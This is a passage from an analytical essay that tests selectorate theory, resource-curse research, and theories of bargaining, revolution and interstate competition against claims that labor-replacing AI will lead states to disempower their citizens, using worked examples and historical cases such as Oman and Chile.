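The simplified formula shows why supporters rarely agree to a purge. With revenue of 1,000, a selectorate of 1,000 and 10 supporters, each supporter receives 10.09 per round. If the ruler halves the coalition, each of the five who remain gets 20.09. A supporter with an even chance of remaining can therefore expect 10.05, slightly less than he has now, because a smaller ratio of supporters to selectorate (W/S) lets the ruler keep more. Unless he likes taking risks, he should oppose the purge, since he is as likely to end up with nothing as to gain.

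A supporter's attitude also depends on what he knows. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith point out that if supporters knew exactly how the leader ranked them, the lowest-ranked would defect as soon as he suspected a purge. The leader therefore has to hide her ranking. She would like to persuade every supporter that he is one of her favorites, but since she would say this to all of them, none has a good reason to believe her.

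### Why a leader's wish is not a forecast

According to selectorate theory, all leaders want small coalitions, whatever the period or technology. This constant preference cannot by itself explain why coalitions grow in one period and shrink in another. If leaders' wishes decided the matter, coalitions would have been shrinking everywhere for centuries, yet Bueno de Mesquita and Smith begin their study from the fact that the number of democracies has grown since the early 1980s, although some countries later turned back.

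Their later work explains the changes by the threats that leaders face, which can lead them to enlarge the coalition even though they want a small W. A leader who mainly fears a coup is likely to purge disloyal members from her coalition. If she mainly fears an uprising, she is likely to enlarge it, because this makes her accountable to more people and gives them less reason to rebel. A leader who is believed to be dying may also enlarge it, since she needs support now and her successor will be the one left with the larger coalition.

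Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested this on 7,269 yearly observations of 162 countries. They measured W on a scale from 0 to 1, using expert ratings of how independent the election authorities and opposition parties were, how hard it was to form or run a party, and whether succession was closed to outsiders. They compared their estimates of the risk of coups and revolutions with the change in W from the year before to two years after. A coup risk ten percentage points higher was associated with a fall in W of about 0.04, and a revolution risk ten points higher was associated with a rise of about 0.014.

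Actual coups and revolutions had no consistent effect on the direction of institutional change once the researchers allowed for differences between small and large coalitions. They take this as support for their theory, because leaders should act on threats before anything happens. The argument is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. A threat that a leader has prevented leaves little trace, so the researchers have to infer it from things like protests and the leader's health. Those conditions could also change institutions without any leader having calculated the risk of a coup.

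The results are still a better guide to AI than the leader's wish, because applying them means asking how AI changes each threat. If mass unemployment made an uprising the main danger, rulers would tend to enlarge their coalitions. If automation left the public powerless but gave a few insiders the means to stage a coup, rulers would tend to purge their coalitions. When both dangers are high, the leader has to guess which is worse. Institutions then become unstable, and nobody can predict which way they will change.

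In the historical data, institutions change least when the leader is in little danger. This is weak evidence about a state that used AI to prevent both coups and uprisings, because even safe rulers in the past depended on supporters who could have turned against them.

The size of the existing coalition also matters. The estimated variance in institutional change is about ten times as large for a country at 0.4 on the scale as for a country at 0.8. Very large coalitions tend to stay large, even when the leader is at risk of losing office. Anyone who predicts that AI will shrink the coalition in an established democracy therefore has to explain what would overcome this stability. The same prediction about a half-democratic country needs less explanation.

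### The forum post's prediction

The Effective Altruism Forum post invokes selectorate theory for the much simpler prediction that as AI shrinks the winning coalition, political systems "will optimize" to favor smaller groups and will increasingly disenfranchise everyone else.

The theory does link a smaller coalition to narrower rewards, but it doesn't imply that the coalition will go on shrinking.

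The word "optimize" obscures this difference because it doesn't specify who is optimizing. In the model, leaders, challengers and supporters each do the best they can for themselves, and nobody chooses what is best for the political system. Most other people would like to prevent the change to W that the leader wants. She gets it only if they can't stop her, so anyone who forecasts that she will succeed has to explain why they can't.

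The claim about disenfranchisement fits the theory even less well if it means taking away people's formal say. A leader wants a large selectorate, so she would rather let everyone vote in an election that changes nothing than abolish the vote. If the claim means only that ordinary people will have less influence, it fits the theory, provided that the winning coalition (W) shrinks.

### Whether people could resist in time

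The author could best reply that people may lose the power to resist before they know they need it. Saddam Hussein gave his supporters no chance to join a rival before he purged them, and gradual automation could remove that chance less visibly. An army officer might keep his rank and salary for years while software took over his unit's work. By the time the ruler stopped paying him, his defection would no longer hurt her.

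Automation could also break up alliances that protect people now. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that an uprising has little chance unless the ruler's coalition at least stands aside, since the coalition commands the state's weapons. Insiders can also side with a crowd or use its protests as an opportunity to remove the leader. After weeks of demonstrations in 2019, insiders deposed Abdelaziz Bouteflika in Algeria and Omar al-Bashir in Sudan.

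Suppose a government first replaces its riot police with drones. Senior officials don't object, because their own positions are safe and they dislike riots. Some years later AI systems take over the officials' work, and by then protesters can no longer help them. The military commanders are replaced last, when no one is left to join them. The police, the officials and the commanders could have stopped the process together at the beginning, but at each stage only the people about to lose their positions had a strong reason to try. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, describes something similar happening without any ruler planning it.

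This reply gives a reason why opposition might fail, which the prediction lacked. It applies best to people whose jobs give them some power to remove a ruler, such as soldiers and senior officials, because they lose that power when they lose their jobs. It applies less well to workers such as accountants, who can still vote after losing theirs.

The reply also depends on people not looking ahead, although supporters in the model do. A commander may have plenty of warning, because he can see the trials of the system that will replace his troops and can probably work out that he will eventually be replaced too. In a democracy, voters and courts would also have several chances to limit an automated police force while human officers still enforced their decisions. A slow change gives people more time to act, even if each step seems less alarming.

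The forum post describes a race to secure positions, which would leave groups less time to resist but would also be easier to notice. The argument that groups will lose power without noticing is therefore more convincing for the slow change that Kulveit and colleagues describe than for the open struggle that the post predicts.

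## Whether income from AI removes the reason to care for citizens

A government could also neglect its citizens simply because it no longer needs the money they earn, even if it lost no supporters. This is the main fear in *The Intelligence Curse*. Drago and Laine argue that AI will give states an income much like oil income, and that these states will neglect their people because investing in them brings no return. Selectorate theory can't settle whether AI resembles oil, but it covers the rest of the argument because its later models include free resources such as oil income.

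### More money and fewer supporters

In the earlier worked example, a leader has revenue R and W supporters, a unit of the public good costs p = 100, and she buys

x = R·W / [p(W + p)]

units of it. With 10 supporters and a revenue of 1,100, she buys one unit. If AI income doubles her revenue to 2,200, she buys two, and each supporter's private goods rise from 100 to 200. Outsiders gain much less than insiders, but they do gain, so new money alone does not hurt them.

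Shrinking the coalition hurts outsiders much more. If it shrinks from 1,000 people to 10 while revenue stays at 1,100, the public good falls from 10 units to one. Restoring the 10 units would require revenue to rise tenfold, to 11,000, at which point each of the 10 supporters would be getting 1,000 units of private goods. If the coalition shrinks only to 100, revenue of 2,000 is enough to keep the public good at 10 units.

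The example leaves out the return that Drago and Laine care about, which is the extra tax that healthy and educated people pay because they produce more. Suppose each unit of the public good brings the leader 50 in extra tax. Each unit then costs her a net 50 instead of 100, so she buys more. If machines take over the work, the extra tax disappears and the net cost returns to 100. The next table shows what happens when the leader also has 1,100 from other sources.

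| Situation | Units of the public good with 1,000 supporters | Units with 10 supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens work, and each unit brings in 50 in tax | 21.0 | 3.7 |
| Machines do the work, and nothing replaces the lost tax | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| Machines do the work, and AI income exactly replaces the lost tax | 19.5 | 1.2 |

With 10 supporters, the leader cuts the public good by about two thirds even when AI income fully replaces the lost tax (last row), because she was buying most of it as an investment that no longer brings a return. With 1,000 supporters, she cuts it by only 7 percent, because she was buying it mainly to please them. The size of the return makes little difference to this contrast. If each unit brought in 90 instead of 50, the cuts would be 90 percent and 9 percent.

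So the theory supports Drago and Laine's reasoning about dictators but largely contradicts it for leaders who need many votes. In the example, an elected leader has more to fear from losing the tax than from losing the incentive, so it matters a great deal whether her government can tax AI companies. But the example counts only what the government provides. People who have lost their wages would need more from the government, and 19.5 units might be far too little.

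### Why unearned income makes repression cheaper

Unearned income becomes more dangerous once citizens can rebel. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith explain this in their 2008 model, published in print in 2009, through coordination goods, which are freedoms and services, such as a free press or free assembly, that help people organize against a ruler. The same goods help people do business. A farmer with a radio and a decent road can learn the price of grain in the next town, and can also hear about a demonstration there. A ruler who shuts down newspapers and restricts travel is therefore safer from revolt but collects less tax, and she loses much less if her income comes from oil.

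Oil income also gives people a stronger reason to rebel. Under a small coalition, the leader and her supporters keep most of the money, so everyone else would gain a great deal from a government that shared it.

The functions in the paper's numerical example make it possible to work out how these forces combine. The chance that a revolt succeeds is

1 / (1 + e^(−(x − 270)/60)),

where x is again the amount of public goods, and rebelling costs each person 7. When the leader provides 233 units, a revolt has a 35 percent chance of success and would gain each rebel about 20. The expected gain is 7, which just equals the cost. At 465 units, a revolt would almost certainly succeed, but people already live so well that they would gain only a little more than 7. Between these two levels, people are both able and willing to rebel. A leader who would otherwise provide 350 units must therefore cut back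 to 233 or go up to 465.

If oil raises the gain from a successful revolt by 10, the leader must either cut public goods to about 192 units, 41 fewer than before, or raise them to about 715, 250 more than before, to prevent a revolt. She also has more money to spend, but repression has become much easier than generosity. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith report a similar pattern in their simulations, where more free resources typically widen the range of coalition sizes at which a leader faces a threat of revolt and make her more likely to respond by cutting public goods.

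AI income could have the same effect. If machines did most of the work, censorship would do less damage to the economy, and control of the government would be worth more. But AI could also lower the chance that a revolt succeeds, however free the press is. If a revolt had no chance of success, the leader in the model would have no need to cut coordination goods or buy people off. She would provide whatever her coalition's size called for, which is very little when the coalition is small.

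### What the tests found

To test the model, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith looked at how countries changed over five years. They measured coordination goods with an index that combined civil liberties, the numbers of radios and general strikes, and whether the government published its tax revenue. They judged the threat of revolt by whether protests, riots, strikes, assassination attempts and revolutions had become more or less common than five years earlier.

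The results for coordination goods cover 108 countries between 1972 and 1994. Where unrest was growing and the coalition was as small as possible, extra oil income or aid worth 10 percent of GDP was associated with a fall in the coordination goods index of about a fifth of a standard deviation. In countries with the largest coalitions, the association was not significant.

The two researchers also studied changes in the coalition, using data from 134 countries between 1962 and 1999. Where unrest was growing and the coalition was fairly small, an additional 10 percent of GDP in oil exports was associated with a fall in W of about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the scale has only five steps, this small average effect must combine many countries that didn't change with a few that changed a lot. One example they give is Chad, where a 2005 change in the law let the president run for a third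 term. Peru and Bulgaria faced similar threats without much oil or aid and became more democratic.

The study's two main measures have a weakness, because general strikes count both as a sign of freedom and as a sign of a threat to the government. The researchers partly address this by reporting similar results when they use civil liberties alone.

The tests are also less clear than the theory about whether oil does harm only when people threaten to revolt. For coordination goods, the estimated effect of oil was at least as large where unrest was falling as where it was growing. When the researchers measured institutional change with their own measure of W, oil had a significant effect only where unrest was growing, but when they used Polity, a widely used index of democracy, the effect was nearly the same in both groups. This slightly supports Drago and Laine, who expect neglect even though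 they think AI will make revolt nearly hopeless. But a country where unrest has fallen may still have a lot of it, so the data don't really test a world without revolt.

A follow-up article, *Leader Survival, Revolutions, and the Nature of Government Finance* (2010), examined whether free resources help leaders keep their jobs. In the working-paper version, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimate that a large rise in protest (one standard deviation over three years) increases a small-coalition leader's risk of losing office by 20 to 30 percent. Extra non-tax revenue worth 10 percent of GDP cuts that risk by about half, and the same amount of oil income cuts it by about a fifth. The oil estimate is no longer statistically significant once they add foreign aid to the analysis. Free resources don't protect leaders with large coalitions in this way, and rising protest doesn't noticeably endanger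 them.

In the follow-up, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also compared each country only with itself at other times. In that comparison, more oil no longer predicted a smaller coalition unless protest was also rising. This evidence is more convincing than the earlier comparisons because it rules out lasting differences between countries, such as those between Norway and Saudi Arabia. It suggests that oil money changes institutions mainly by affecting how a threatened ruler responds. They found no sign that protest mattered in this way for non-tax revenue as a whole, but they did not repeat the stricter comparison for it.

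They also used earthquakes to study protest, since no leader can foresee or prevent them. In countries with the smallest coalitions, a serious earthquake raised protest by about a fifth of a standard deviation. A one-step improvement in press freedom, for example from "not free" to "partially free", raised it by slightly more. A dictator therefore has some reason to fear a free press, although this effect was not significant in every version of the analysis.

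Most of this evidence concerns freedoms rather than welfare. In a note to the 2009 article, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith say that measures of health depended much less strongly on free resources than freedoms did. A ruler with oil may censor newspapers and still pay for clinics, since clinics don't do much to help people organize. The intelligence curse also covers schools, wages and support for the unemployed, but these results best support the part about freedom.

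### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Some rulers with oil money do spend it on their people. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single ruler for decades. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept control of the oil money. The amount of money cannot explain the difference, because both countries had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014.

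Eibl and Hertog argue that whether an oil state provides for its people depends on the kind of threat its ruler faces. Like Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, they expect oil states to neglect their people by default. But when an organized movement with mass support tries to take over the central government, the ruler has a reason to win people over, and oil gives him the money to do so while also paying for a bigger army. A separatist movement doesn't have the same effect, because better schools are unlikely to satisfy people who want their own country.

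Oman fits this explanation well because its policy changed suddenly. When the country began to earn oil money in the 1960s, Sultan Said refused to spend it on development. He told British diplomats that they had lost India by educating its people. In 1968, he spent three quarters of his budget on defense, 1.3 percent on health and 0.8 percent on education. By then a rebellion in the southern region of Dhofar had become a Marxist movement that wanted to liberate the whole country, and a second group soon began organizing in the cities. In July 1970, Said's son Qaboos overthrew him with British support.

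Qaboos ordered new schools and clinics within days of taking power. Government spending more than doubled by 1971 and rose by another 70 percent in 1972. Oman had three schools in 1970 and 68 in 1973. Military spending rose too, and the government had defeated the rebels by 1976. British reports from the time, which Eibl and Hertog read in the archives, show that Qaboos saw development as a way to prevent revolution.

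British advisers strongly influenced Oman, and a quarrel within the ruling family also played a part, so Oman alone can't prove the explanation. Eibl and Hertog therefore tested it on a worldwide sample, comparing each country that faced such a movement with a weighted combination of unthreatened countries that had followed a similar path until then. In oil-rich countries, a movement aimed at the central government raised secondary school enrollment by about 15 percentage points over the next 15 years and reduced inequality in health and education. The evidence on primary schools was mixed. Foreign backing does not seem to explain the pattern, since the effect was if anything stronger in countries without it.

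The 2009 model predicts that a ruler with oil and a small coalition will respond to a threat by cutting public goods. Oman appears to contradict this because the model has only one kind of public good, which both makes people content and helps them organize. Qaboos could separate these effects. He built schools and clinics without giving people a say in government, and Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers with oil generally prefer welfare to political reform because it lets them keep control. A state living on AI income might also keep its people healthy and comfortable without giving them political power.

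Drago and Laine know this research and offer three replies. The first is that a threat of revolt doesn't break the resource curse, because the ruler would still rather neglect his people and only the threat stops him. This is true, but it is also true of almost any ruler in selectorate theory, and citizens still benefit as long as something forces the ruler to provide for them.

They next reply that a ruler who gives in to a threat can go back to repression later. Oman's record is somewhat reassuring, because child mortality was still very low more than 30 years after the rebels' defeat. Eibl and Hertog expect welfare programs to last once they exist, partly because cutting them would give opponents something to rally around. But this protects the programs only while opponents can still be dangerous.

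The remaining reply, that surveillance and drones would make revolt nearly hopeless, is therefore the most important. If Drago and Laine are right, rulers would no longer face the pressure that changed Oman, and they would lose the main reason not to cut welfare later. Eibl and Hertog's findings would then offer little comfort to people living under a dictator. The findings matter less for a democracy, where voters can remove a government without a revolt.

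### How strong the resource curse is

The comparison with oil also assumes that oil does harm. Michael Ross made the best-known case for this in a 2001 study. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, credit that study with making the question a major field of research. Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic. Many later studies supported this finding. For example, Jay Ulfelder found that resource-rich authoritarian governments were less likely than other authoritarian governments to give way to democracy.

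Smith and Waldner argue that this research is less consistent than it looks. Some researchers claim that oil makes countries less democratic, while others claim only that it helps existing dictatorships survive. For AI, only the first claim would give people in today's democracies much reason to worry. Early studies also tended to compare different countries at the same time, and oil states may differ from others in many ways unrelated to oil.

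Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged Ross's conclusion in 2011. They followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that reliance on oil and minerals does not promote dictatorship in the long run. Smith and Waldner partly agree, based on regional differences. Latin American oil producers have become democratic since the early 1980s, as have Mexico and Indonesia, both long-standing dictatorships before then. Smith and Waldner think the political curse is almost entirely limited to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that elsewhere oil may even have helped some new democracies last.

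Many studies of welfare compare oil states with countries that have the same income per person. Eibl and Hertog point out that oil itself raises a country's income, sometimes enormously, so these studies compare a suddenly rich oil state with a country that has been developing for generations. This makes the oil state's schools and hospitals look worse than they should. A fairer comparison would be with the same country if it had never found oil, but nobody can observe that. A few studies try to avoid this bias, and they find that resources improve health and education. Both of Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's papers adjust for income per person, so the same bias could affect their results.

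Drago and Laine could fairly reply that their argument requires only that unearned income leads to neglect under some conditions, not that oil has this effect on average across all countries. Most of these researchers accept that such conditions exist and mainly dispute how common they are. That dispute makes it harder to justify treating the resource curse as the normal outcome and Norway as the rare exception.

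The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, doubts that countries at a very different stage of development could easily copy Norway. His doubt applies less to the rich democracies that are likely to receive much of the income from AI, because many of them, like Norway, have long-established elections, courts and newspapers.

According to Smith and Waldner, the sociologist Theda Skocpol argued that the Shah of Iran relied so much on oil that he did not rule in alliance with any independent social class, which helps explain why the revolution of 1979 succeeded. In selectorate theory, money keeps a leader in office only if she spends it on people who can keep her there. The same would hold for a ruler with a large AI income, unless machines could protect her from everyone who might remove her.

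### Whether AI income is like oil income

Ownership is the clearest difference between AI income and the income of a rentier state. When the economist Hossein Mahdavy defined the rentier state in 1970, he was describing governments that received payments directly from foreigners. Private companies own most advanced AI, so a government gets income from it only by taxing them. A dictator might take over the companies instead. In a democracy, the owners would keep much of the money and could use it to influence the government.

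A better comparison may therefore be with American states where private companies own the oil and coal. Ellis Goldberg, Erik Wibbels and Eric Mvukiyehe studied these states over a period going back to the late 1920s. According to Smith and Waldner, they found that income from oil and coal was associated with lower taxes and less competitive elections for governor. This is one of the few results suggesting that resource wealth can weaken political competition in a rich democracy, even when the government doesn't own the resource. But lower taxes and less competitive elections are much milder than abandoning the population, and voters in those states could still remove their governors.

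Citizens can also own part of the income. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend, whatever work they do, from a fund built up with oil revenue. A politician who wants to cut the dividend has to face them at the next election. An AI fund could work the same way if a government set it up while citizens still had the votes to insist on it.

Unlike an oil field, an AI company can change its legal home or shift its profits abroad. Its data centers and power supply are harder to move, but it can build the next ones elsewhere. A government that wants to tax AI companies may therefore have to offer them reliable electricity, honest courts and political stability. In selectorate theory, resources are free if a government can collect them without providing good conditions. Collecting AI income would not require educated workers, but it might still require good government. Citizens would share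 some of the benefits, since courts and power grids can serve them too, though companies could also demand low taxes and special treatment.

AI companies also need customers. If they sold mainly to ordinary people, their income would depend on those people having money, and a government would have some reason to make sure those people had it. Drago and Laine reply that companies and states could trade mostly with one another in land, energy, computing power and robots. This is possible but much more speculative than their claim about jobs, and oil states are not a precedent for it because they can sell to consumers in other countries.

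Many countries might get no AI income at all. Their workers could lose their jobs to systems owned abroad, so the government would lose income tax and gain little in return. This shortage of money would be the opposite of the resource curse, and in selectorate theory a shortage can push a leader into reform. But if people could no longer produce anything that machines couldn't make more cheaply, giving them more freedom would bring in no money, so the shortage would no longer push the leader to reform. Drago and Laine say little about this case, although it may be the worse one.

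AI income also fits poorly into the existing tests, because it would mostly reach governments as tax. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith measured free resources as oil exports, foreign aid and non-tax revenue. Tax from a fully automated company would meet their definition of free resources, because it doesn't depend on citizens' work, but it would not appear in any of these measures. Their estimates can suggest the direction of AI income's effect on a government, but not its size.

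Drago and Laine's own warning sign has a similar problem. They would watch for corporate taxes to reach the share of state revenue that oil supplies in Norway or Saudi Arabia. But corporate tax also comes from banks, shops and factories that employ many people, and it rises in any boom. In Ireland, a small number of foreign technology and drug companies already pay a large part of the tax the state collects, and the country is still a democracy with public schools and hospitals. The share can also stay low while the danger grows, because automated companies might replace millions of workers and pay very little tax.

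Norway gets a high share of its revenue from one source, yet it escaped the resource curse. Such a share therefore shows at most that a government could neglect its people and still fund itself. A better measure would be the share of its revenue that a government would still collect if its citizens stopped working. Researchers could also track whether press freedom, school budgets and the competitiveness of elections decline as that share rises.

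## Arguments that rest on other theories of the state

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, David Duvenaud said that Western states have treated people well for the last 200 or 300 years "because they've needed us". Duvenaud is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. He is talking about whole populations, not winning coalitions, though anyone who has watched Grey's video could mistake the remark for selectorate theory.

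Other theories of the state deal with whole populations more directly than selectorate theory does. Charles Tilly and Margaret Levi argue that people gained a say in government by bargaining over taxes and military service. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the rich gave the poor the vote to prevent revolution. Ian Morris, and more recently MacInnes and co-authors, hold that competition between states favors whatever kind of society makes the best use of current technology. Writers on AI risk use all of these ideas, sometimes without separating them, although labor-replacing AI would affect the mechanism each describes differently.

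### Bargaining over taxes and soldiers

Tilly's *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) covers a thousand years in which European rulers fought one another almost constantly. War was expensive, and when kings took money and men by force, people hid their wealth, fled or rebelled. Bargaining was often easier. These bargains produced parliaments, courts and rights that later rulers found hard to abolish.

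Levi starts from the ruler's self-interest, as selectorate theory does. In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) she assumes that rulers want as much revenue as they can get, and that the amount depends on taxpayers' bargaining power and the cost of collection. Most taxation relies on what she calls quasi-voluntary compliance. People pay because they believe the government will keep its promises and their neighbors are paying too, although anyone who refuses risks punishment.

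Suppose a king can raise 100 in tax by force but has to spend 40 on collectors and soldiers. If a parliament agrees to the tax, collecting the same 100 costs only 10. Its consent is worth 30 to him, so he should be willing to give up anything he values at less than 30 in exchange, such as some control over how he spends the money.

This parliament may have no power to replace the king. Its members matter because they can make revenue expensive to collect, whereas members of the winning coalition (W) matter because they could put a rival in office. Parliament's size matters less than W's. A few bankers who can move their money abroad may get more from a king than a million peasants whose crops stand in open fields.

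Military service gives people something to bargain with, but they don't always get anything for it. Britain in 1918 illustrates the link between service and the vote. About two in five British men could not vote before the First World War. After conscripting millions of men, Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and many women over 30, and people at the time often gave the women's war work as the reason. But French women had worked in munitions factories too, and they could not vote until 1944. Prussia introduced general conscription in 1814, decades before it held a general election.

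War may also explain less than Tilly thought. Rulers want revenue in peacetime too, and better transport and communications let them govern distant provinces directly at a lower cost.

The bargaining theory suits the arguments of Kulveit and colleagues, who cite both Tilly and Levi, and of Drago and Laine. Drago and Laine write that citizens can remove their leaders because leaders cannot have an economy or an army without the people. If a few AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did the fighting, citizens would have little left to withhold. Writers who use Tilly and Levi do not have to explain why the loss of jobs would shrink W, as those who use selectorate theory do.

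The theory predicts that bargaining power would pass to whoever supplied the revenue, so rulers still couldn't ignore everybody. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, expects that AI companies could gain the power to launch the equivalent of a national strike by cutting off a country's access to their systems. Prussia shows how far a government can go in rewarding its biggest taxpayers. From 1849 it divided voters into three classes that each paid a third of the taxes and had equal weight in elections. In city elections in Essen, the head of the Krupp steel company was at times the only voter in the top class, so he chose a third of the council.

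Tilly and Levi explain how people gained rights better than they explain how people might lose them. Kulveit and colleagues think a state that no longer needed its citizens' taxes could more easily take back their power. That is plausible, but the bargains Tilly describes produced institutions that outlasted the needs behind them. Britain, France and the United States have all stopped conscripting soldiers, and none of them took the vote away from young men. This is only a partial test, because all three still needed those men to pay taxes. Even so, the bargaining theory gives more reason to expect that citizens would win few new concessions than that they would lose the ones they have.

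### The vote as protection against revolution

In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, the poor don't trust the rich to keep paying them once the danger of revolt has passed. Giving the poor the vote solves this problem because it lets them decide on taxes even when there is no danger of revolt.

A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose the poor can threaten a successful revolution in only one year out of ten, perhaps after a lost war. A revolution would destroy a good deal but leave each of them with 40 a year from then on. The rich can afford to pay each of them 100 in a year when revolution threatens, but they will pay nothing in the other years. If people value each year at 0.9 of the year before, a revolution is worth

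40/(1 − 0.9) = 400.

The offer is worth 100 now plus an average of 10 in each later year, or

100 + 10 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 190.

The poor are therefore better off revolting. But if the vote would let them collect 45 a year in taxes on the rich, it is worth 450 to them, and they should accept the vote.

If the poor can instead threaten revolution in nine years out of ten, payments of 44 in each of those years are worth about 400, so the rich can prevent a revolution without giving up control. The rich may therefore extend the vote when the threat is rare but only make payments when it is constant. Imperial Germany fits this prediction fairly well. A large socialist movement worried its governments for decades, and they introduced social insurance early but kept parliament weak.

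People can threaten a revolution without having any part in choosing the leader. Their influence in this theory depends on whether they could overthrow the whole system, so a large disenfranchised population can have great influence while W stays small. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's 2008 model, by contrast, revolution is an additional danger to a leader who is already trying to satisfy a coalition.

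Britain's Reform Act of 1832 is among the best evidence for Acemoglu and Robinson's theory. It followed serious riots, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, said openly that he wanted reform to prevent revolution. The theory explains other reforms less well. In 1867 the Conservatives extended the vote partly to outdo the Liberals, and New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 although nobody expected them to revolt.

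The theory's most useful lesson for AI is that promises to people become less believable as those people lose power. Some writers hope that governments will pay everyone a basic income once machines do the work. In the example, such a promise becomes less believable as the threat of revolution becomes rarer, and it is worthless once the threat has gone. People who expect to lose their power should therefore ask for lasting control over the government, or ownership of the machines, while they can still threaten revolution. Drago and Laine similarly warn against relying on any arrangement that leaves people comfortable but powerless.

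But losing their jobs doesn't make people harmless. Carvalho himself describes how the Industrial Revolution destroyed old ways of living and led to the threat of socialist revolution, and how the advanced economies built welfare states in response. AI could at first have the same effect, since millions of newly unemployed people would have a grievance and plenty of time. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory would then predict concessions.

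Carvalho explores a different outcome, which he presents as an unlikely catastrophe. In this scenario, AI would break the mutual dependence between capital and labor, giving elites an incentive to undo the reforms of the twentieth century, including public education. But if those reforms were a response to the threat of revolution, elites who no longer need workers still can't safely undo them unless they can defeat an uprising. Kulveit and colleagues fill this gap by suggesting that a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and stop it before it had any effect.

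Acemoglu and Robinson's theory also covers attempts to take the vote back by coup. The rich are more likely to support a coup when voters tax them heavily and they would lose little from it. Industrialists have more to lose than landowners because violence and strikes interrupt their business. A natural extension of the theory is that the owner of a fully automated factory, who would have less to fear from strikes, might view a coup more as a landowner would.

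### Whether states built schools because they needed workers

Kulveit and colleagues use schools as evidence that states have depended on their people. They argue that governments needed educated workers and motivated soldiers, and so had a reason to invest in public education. They cite two works when they describe mass schooling as a response to this dependence, and one is Agustina Paglayan's *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022).

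Paglayan argues instead that governments expanded primary schools mainly to teach obedience, after mass violence had frightened the people in power. Most European and Latin American countries had enrolled the majority of their children before becoming democracies. Governments often intended the schools to keep pupils in their social position. Frederick II of Prussia worried that if country children learned too much, they would run off to the cities to become clerks.

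Paglayan collected enrollment figures for 40 countries between 1828 and 2015 and compared those that had a civil war with those that did not. In nondemocratic countries, about 20 percent of children were in primary school before the war. Over the next 20 years, enrollment rose by 11.2 percentage points more than expected from the comparison countries. Banking crises had no such effect, so governments were not responding to just any crisis. Paglayan admits that other changes at the time of a war could explain part of the increase.

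Her closer study of Chile deals with some of these doubts. Bills to create a national school system had failed in 1843 and 1849. In 1859 radicals in the mining province of Atacama started a civil war, and at first they outnumbered the government's forces by four to one. President Manuel Montt had barely mentioned primary schools in his speeches to Congress in the two years before the war. One month after it ended, he called common schools the most urgent task Congress could take up, saying they would correct the bad habits of the masses. Congress passed a national school law in 1860.

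The government then concentrated its new schools in Atacama. A need for skilled miners doesn't easily explain this, because neighboring Coquimbo, where the rebels had lost quickly, also had copper and silver mines but got few new schools. The government also wasn't trying to please its former enemies, because the rebels had wanted the Church kept out of state affairs and the new schools taught Catholic doctrine.

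Paglayan accepts that states sometimes educated people for their labor or military service. In her account, industrial plans drove schooling in the Soviet Union in the 1930s and in East Asia in the 1950s, and wars between states led to some of Europe's school reforms. But Prussia expanded its schools before it industrialized, while England, the first industrial country, lagged behind. The claim by Kulveit and colleagues has some support in other research that Paglayan discusses, but her own findings mostly point to another explanation.

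They could correctly reply that a state that needs obedient citizens still depends on them. But this dependence is closer to Acemoglu and Robinson's threat of revolution than to Tilly's bargaining. A government that runs schools to prevent rebellion would not close them just because machines had taken over people's work. It might lose interest in them if surveillance kept order more cheaply, or it might keep them open and use AI tutors to teach obedience more effectively. The survival of public schools would therefore be weak evidence that people still had influence.

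The United States may be an exception. According to *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools*, Education Next's review of Paglayan's later book, almost all white men could already vote when the movement for public schools took off in the 1830s. After the Civil War, newly enfranchised Black citizens pressed Southern states to set up school systems. Paglayan suggests that rebellions in the 1780s and 1790s had already persuaded American leaders that schools could keep order. Both motives may have played a part, but a government that has to win votes has a reason to fund schools even if it doesn't fear rebellion or need workers.

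### Competition between states

Duvenaud follows his remark about need with a more specific reason, which is that freedom, private property and self-determination have been the most effective recipe for growth. His argument therefore rests mainly on competition between states. In his account, people don't have to withhold taxes or threaten a revolution, because free countries become richer and stronger than the others. The 80,000 Hours summary of the interview explicitly attributes democracy to this competitive pressure, since countries that educated and empowered their citizens built better armies and more productive economies.

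Drago and Laine take the historical case for this view from Morris's *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, which argues that societies change their values and structure when they change their main technology. Nearly all farming societies became hierarchical and male-dominated. Industrial states did better with efficient markets, educated workers, prosperous consumers and enough freedom for scientists and entrepreneurs. Drago and Laine add that many of the less patriarchal farming societies used hoes instead of plows, which made men's upper-body strength less valuable.

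*Anarchy as Architect* (2024), by MacInnes and co-authors, argues that a state cannot freely choose its form of society because it has to keep up with its rivals. Suppose a state survives only if its strength is within 3 points of the strongest state's, and every country today has a strength of 10 and a welfare level of 6. A new technology then makes two other societies possible, a free one with strength 11 and welfare 9 and a repressive one with strength 16 and welfare 2. Everyone could be better off in the free society. But as soon as one country chooses repression, the others need a strength of at least 13 to survive. Only repression provides that, so welfare falls to 2 everywhere.

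None of this depends on W. A leader may be safe from rivals at home while her country falls behind its neighbors. She may also treat her people well without needing any of them in her coalition, because a well-treated population makes the state stronger.

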